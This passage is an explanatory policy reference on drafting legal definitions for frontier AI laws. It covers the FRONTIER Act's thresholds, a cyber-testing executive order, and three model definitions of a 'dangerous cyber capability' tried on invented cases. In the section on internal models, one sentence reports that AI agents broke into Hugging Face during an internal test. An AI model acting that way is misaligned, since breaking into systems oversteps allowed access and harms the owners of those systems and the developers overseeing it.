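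|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" assistance | Assistance that is "not publicly available", including help with cyber weapons |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | An incident only if someone dies or is injured | An incident even if nobody is hurt |
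| Property damage | Covers tangible and intangible property | The same, but excludes falls in the value of shares |

The test for a large developer is better in some ways. It counts spending, and it is reapplied on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can't remain exempt for most of a year. But a laboratory with no revenue is still not "large", however much it spends. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed private organisation to assess its safety measures. That assessor has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is far from a test that examiners can apply.

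Some of the bill's drafting is careless. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns a developer directly. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, but in the list of computing that counts toward 10^26, the same phrase seems to mean further training. The sections on rulemaking refer to the definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l)", although the definitions are numbered. A court could work out the meaning because the letters match the numbers in order, with (l) for the twelfth.

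A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this power "narrow". Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum contents for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing the private assessors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The bill grants these powers expressly, so the rules should face little difficulty under *Loper Bright*.

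A more serious flaw is that the Under Secretary may raise the bill's coverage thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Those advances let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, the Under Secretary could publish a finding about the problem but could not lower the threshold to cover them.

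Drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that no official could suddenly bring them under the law. Requiring a long notice period for any reduction could have done that. The bill already delays every change by at least 180 days, on top of the time for public comments, and requires a review only every two years. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, so California couldn't fill the gap.

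The bill has been in committee since July, and its future is uncertain. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan instead published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, but the text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. A sponsor would then have to reintroduce it and could fix the definitions.

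## A worked draft: defining a dangerous cyber capability

Drafting one definition from start to finish helps show how these problems interact. The example is a legal term for AI models good enough at hacking to need special safeguards.

The US government is already working on such a term. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures cyber abilities and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency controls the designation, and the order doesn't authorise mandatory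 licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains.

If the threshold is secret, a developer can't predict whether its model will pass, and outsiders can't check whether the government treated two similar models alike. The agencies had 60 days to design the wider framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still not public on 13 October and that it was unclear even which models it covered. The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But it could still publish the passing score and the testing method, as examination boards do.

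The three drafts below are illustrations written for this reference. They contain no technical detail about attacks, and their numbers are placeholders.

### Drafting conventions

The offices that draft bills for the US House of Representatives and the UK government publish advice for their own staff, and much of it applies directly to AI laws.

One important choice is between "means" and "includes". Under the convention in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), "means" gives the complete meaning of a term, while "includes" leaves room for things the definition doesn't list. The US defense act for fiscal year 2019, which Cavello and colleagues reproduce, provides that "artificial intelligence" *includes* five broad groups of systems and techniques, so something outside all five could still count. If a cyber definition "includes" models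 that score 50% on a test, a regulator could argue that it also covers a model that scores 40%. A drafter can use both words, for example by saying that "vessel" means a ship or boat and includes a hovercraft. But the Commonwealth's *Definitions and Interpretation Provisions* warns against the single phrase "means and includes", which leaves the reader unsure whether the list is complete.

A legal definition should use each term in only one sense and avoid using different terms for the same thing. *House Legislative Counsel's Manual on Drafting Style* (Hussey and Forstater, 1995) tells drafters to repeat the right word instead of showing off synonyms, and not to use a word in two senses without a clear warning. The FRONTIER Act seems to use "substantial modification" in two senses without such a warning. A cyber law that switched between "attack", "intrusion" and "offensive operation" would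 encourage lawyers to look for three different meanings.

A defined term keeps its set meaning wherever the definition applies, even against everyday usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. But the choice of label still matters. The UK Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024) warns that a label's natural meaning can influence how people interpret the definition, and gives "child", used for a young person in care, as an example of a misleading label. "Dangerous" is a milder case. A developer whose model meets the test could argue that the model isn't really dangerous because competent defenders would stop its attacks. Hussey and Forstater would let a drafter invent a term with fewer associations, such as "Category C model", while the UK office prefers a label that gives the reader some clue to the meaning. The drafts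 here keep "dangerous" because it is easy to remember, but "advanced" might be safer in a real bill.

Definitions are also a bad place for duties, because few readers expect to find them there. The UK office gives the example of an "information notice", defined as a notice requiring someone to send the regulator a return within 30 days. It would instead write one rule letting the regulator ask for information, another requiring the recipient to reply, and a definition of the notice that refers to the first rule. A cyber law might make the same mistake by defining a dangerous capability as "a score of 50% or more on the test that the developer must run before release". If the developer never runs the test, its model has no score, and the developer can argue that a phrase in a definition did not require it to run the test.

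A definition should not be circular. Most drafters would notice that "a dangerous cyber capability means a capability that makes a model dangerous in cyber operations" is useless, but loops between two definitions are harder to spot. Suppose a bill defines a "covered model" as one that needs "enhanced safeguards", and "enhanced safeguards" as the measures suitable for a covered model. Each definition looks reasonable alone, but together they give an examiner no facts for deciding whether a model is covered.

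Hussey and Forstater prefer "within 30 days after" an event to "within 30 days of" it, which could also mean the 30 days before. The UK office prefers "25% or more" to "not less than 25%". Both offices advise against defining a term "unless the context otherwise requires", because the reader then has to guess when the context requires a different meaning.

### What an examiner needs beyond the wording

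An examiner may still be unable to apply a definition that follows all of this advice. The law must also specify who decides, on what date the model must meet the test, which evidence counts, how to treat measurement error, and what happens if the evidence is missing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends matching a threshold to the law's purpose. A law against cyberattacks, for example, could use a model's score on tests of its ability to find software flaws. The report also raises questions about timing, agreement on the method and outside verification, which are similar to the three conditions for an examinable definition.

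A cyber test has the same timing problem as other capability tests, but outsiders can verify its result more easily than a compute total because an independent laboratory can repeat the test. Agreeing on the method is harder. Bommasani and colleagues leave open which evaluations are trustworthy enough, though they suggest that testing by the American and British government institutes may provide some guidance.

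### Three versions of the definition

All three versions trigger the same duty:

> A developer must secure the weights of a model with a dangerous cyber capability, monitor the model's use and notify the Office before anyone except the developer's testing staff uses the model.

The Office is the regulator. "Developer" means a person who trains a model, and includes a person who gives someone else's model further training.

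**The principle**

> "Model with a dangerous cyber capability" means a model that could contribute substantially to serious harm through unauthorised access to computers.

The cyber example in President Biden's executive order used similarly broad language, referring to "powerful" operations against a "wide range" of targets, as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

**The exact rule**

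> 1. "Model with a dangerous cyber capability" means a model that completed 200 or more of the 400 tasks in an official test.
> 2. "Official test" means a test in which an approved laboratory gives a model 400 tasks that the Office has chosen and kept secret. Each task takes place in a closed simulation of a computer network and would take an experienced security professional about a day.
> 3. The laboratory must use the standard tools that the Office has published, give the model one attempt at each task and allow no human help.
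> 4. The number of completed tasks is final. Nobody may adjust it for measurement error.
> 5. A developer that trains a frontier model from the beginning must have an approved laboratory run an official test on it before anyone except the developer's testing staff uses it.

The difficulty of the tasks matters more than the figure of 200, because a model that completes half of a set of easy tasks may be harmless. The Office would have to test existing models on the tasks before choosing a passing score.

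Paragraph 1 uses "completed" instead of "can complete" so that the examiner only has to read the laboratory's report. It uses "an official test" instead of "its latest official test" so that a developer can't escape the definition by retesting a model until it gets a low enough result. A model that completes 52% of such tasks on average has about a one in five chance of completing fewer than 200 in any one test. If only the latest result counted, a developer that could run up to five more tests with fresh tasks would have about a two in three chance of getting a result below 200, and could then stop testing.

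**The layered version**

> 1. "Model with a dangerous cyber capability" means a model that could contribute substantially to serious harm through unauthorised access to computers. This definition is intended to put safeguards in place before such harm occurs.
> 2. The Office must presume that a model fits the definition if the model meets any of these conditions:
>    - Condition A: it completed 181 or more of the 400 tasks in an official test.
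>    - Condition B: it was produced by further training a model that meets condition A or B, and it has had no official test of its own.
>    - Condition C: it is a frontier model that has had no official test.
> 3. The laboratory must run the official test twice, once with the standard tools and once with the best publicly available tools that could not complete the tasks without a capable model. The higher result counts.
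> 4. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model probably does not fit the definition. The developer must rely on evidence that an approved laboratory can reproduce, and not on safeguards against misuse. The Office must decide within 30 days of receiving the evidence, and the presumption applies until then.
> 5. The Office may decide that a model fits the definition even if the model meets none of the conditions. It must give the developer its evidence and reasons, and the decision takes effect 14 days later.
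> 6. The Office must review the test every year. It may by regulation change the tasks, the tools or the figure of 181, or replace the test with another measure. It must publish its reasons at least 60 days before a change takes effect, and the old test applies until then.

This version also needs the exact rule's definition of an official test, its limits on attempts and human help, and its duty to test.

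The House office discourages purpose statements that merely summarise a bill, because any difference between the summary and the rules can cause trouble, but it accepts that stating the objective may help with a particularly complex provision. In this draft, the purpose sentence helps an examiner assess a model that has not yet harmed anyone, because the rule is meant to apply before harm occurs.

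Condition B refers to itself so that a company can't escape the definition by doing the further training in two rounds. Every chain of further training leads back to a model with a test score, so the condition isn't circular. The conditions have letters because, as the UK office points out, a later drafter can insert a condition AA without relabelling the rest.

A score of 181 is the lowest whose 95% range, calculated with the formula in the section on capability tests, reaches 50%. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 50% would score below 200 almost half the time, but below 181 only about 3% of the time. The drawback is that a model with a true pass rate of 45% would also reach 181 almost half the time.

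| What the examiner needs | Principle | Exact rule | Layered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, then the Office or a court | The laboratory | The laboratory, then the Office |
| Date | Not stated | When the laboratory reports | From the start for an untested frontier model; otherwise when the laboratory reports or the Office's decision takes effect |
| Evidence | Anything relevant | The number of completed tasks | Test results, then other evidence that a laboratory can reproduce |
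| Margin of error | Not stated | None | 19 tasks below the midpoint of 200 |
| Missing evidence | Not stated | The definition doesn't cover the model | The Office presumes that the definition covers the model |

### Six invented files

| File | Principle | Exact rule | Layered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear pass:** the model completed 312 tasks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Within the margin:** it completed 192 | Examiners could disagree | Not covered | Covered unless the developer rebuts |
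| **Added tools:** it completed 150 with standard tools and 260 with a free add-on | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered unless the developer rebuts |
| **Derivative:** a start-up further trained an open model that had completed 230, and didn't test the result | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered until a test or other evidence clears it |
| **No test:** customers have used a frontier model for two months | Unclear | Not covered, but the developer broke the duty to test | Covered until a test or other evidence clears it |
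| **Internal only:** the model completed 240, and 3,000 employees use it to write software | Examiners could disagree | Covered | Covered |

The model that completed 192 tasks falls eight short of the exact rule's threshold, and another set of 400 could easily have put it over. Under the layered version, its developer could ask for a second test. If the model completed 170 of 400 new tasks, its total would be 362 out of 800, and the whole 95% range would be below 50%. The Office would probably accept that as a rebuttal. Under the principle, one examiner might think that a model that can do a day of professional hacking in nearly half of its attempts obviously contributes "substantially". Another might compare it with models that attackers already have and conclude that it adds little, and a more accurate score wouldn't settle their disagreement.

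The right answer for the file on added tools depends on what the law is measuring. The exact rule treats developers equally by fixing the tools, but attackers can use any tools they like. Suppose the add-on helps a model keep track of long tasks. The layered version counts the higher score the model gets with the add-on, unless the add-on could complete the tasks without a capable model. Without that exception, a weak model attached to a powerful hacking program would meet the definition. The laboratory can check whether the exception applies by running the same add-on with a much weaker model. If the weak model completes 240 tasks, most of the ability comes from the add-on, but if it completes 20, most comes from the better model. A result of 130 would be harder to interpret.

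The start-up trained the open model to answer questions about insurance. Under the exact rule, the new version has no score, and the start-up has no duty to test it because it didn't train the model from the beginning. The Office could argue that this is still the same model, but the rule doesn't define when a changed model becomes a new one. Condition B addresses this by requiring the start-up to either test its version or adopt the safeguards. That is a heavy burden for an insurance chatbot, and if a thousand companies adapt the same model, the approved laboratories may not be able to keep up. Condition B also doesn't cover the opposite case, where someone takes a model that completed only 120 tasks and trains it for hacking. The Office would have to find that model and use its power under paragraph 5.

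The exact rule can reward developers for not testing. Suppose the fine for not testing is $1 million and the safeguards cost $10 million. A developer that expects its model to exceed 200 saves $9 million by not testing it. Condition C reverses this incentive by giving an untested frontier model the heavier treatment until someone tests it. Hussey and Forstater distinguish "considers", for an exercise of judgment, from "is deemed", for a legal fiction. Condition C uses "presume" because nobody has judged the untested model to be dangerous and the developer should be able to prove that it isn't.

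For the internal model, the exact and layered versions give the same result. Neither mentions release, so the duty begins when anyone beyond the testing staff uses the model. Under the principle, the developer could argue that a model outsiders can't reach couldn't contribute to serious harm. The Office would reply that thieves could copy the weights, or that the model could act on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from an internal test. The Office has the better argument, but the wording doesn't settle the dispute. Under all three versions, the Office may not know that an internal model exists unless the developer or a whistleblower reports it.

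The layered version covers all six models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who write both a draft and its test files tend to get the result they want. The files also include no obviously harmless model, such as a frontier model trained on text with all computer code removed. Condition C would still cover that model until someone tested it. A fairer trial would use files written by someone who wants the draft to fail.

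### What the layered version costs

The principle is 21 words long, the exact rule about 140 and the layered version about 375, counting the parts it borrows. The shortest draft is also the hardest to apply, so length isn't the main problem. The UK's Office of Tax Simplification (2017) concluded that having many definitions may contribute to complexity but doesn't necessarily mean that a law is complex.

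Expert time is the greater burden. If each task takes a professional about a day, checking once that all 400 can be solved takes 400 working days, or nearly two years for one person. The Office would have to repeat much of that work whenever the tasks leaked or it replaced them. The exact rule requires this work too, but the layered version adds a second run with other tools, decisions on rebuttals within 30 days, and a search for dangerous models that meet none of the conditions. An office as small as New York's DIGIT probably couldn't do all of this yet.

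There would also be more disputes, because developers could argue about which public tools are the "best", whether an add-on needs a "capable" model, and whether a laboratory can reproduce their evidence. The principle's vague words would apply again whenever a developer tried to rebut the presumption or the Office used paragraph 5. These disputes would at least be about the hard cases, since a developer whose model completed 312 tasks would have few grounds for argument.

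The extra work is worthwhile when the duty is expensive, mistakes in either direction are serious and the regulator has good technical staff. The principle may be enough when the duty is light, such as keeping test records, or in the first year or two, before anyone has built a reliable test. The exact rule suits an office that has many models to classify and few specialists.

An easy middle option is to add one sentence to the exact rule: "The Office must treat a frontier model that has had no official test as having completed 200 tasks." This removes the incentive to avoid testing and leaves almost nothing to argue about. A drafter working with a small regulator should probably start there, and add rules on derivatives and tools when cases show a need for them.

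### Questions for testing a draft

The House office asks the sponsors of any new bill whom it covers, who will administer it, what happens if people don't comply, when it takes effect and how it fits with existing law. For a definition in a frontier AI law, these more specific questions are useful:

- Is the definition complete, or does a word such as "includes" leave it open?
- Does every chain of defined terms end in a fact that someone can find?
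- If someone deleted the definitions, would every duty still be in the law?
- Who decides whether a model or event fits, and does anyone else who applies the term have to follow that decision?
- On what date must it fit, and can the developer know the answer by then?
- Which record contains the evidence, and can the examiner demand it?
- What happens to a result just below the line, and can the developer keep trying until it gets one?
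- Would a developer be better off without the evidence?
- What is the cheapest change that would take a model outside the definition, and how dangerous would the model still be?
- Who can change the number, the test and the unit of measurement, and which version applies in the meantime?
- Have several examiners tried the draft on the same files, including some from a person who wanted it to fail?
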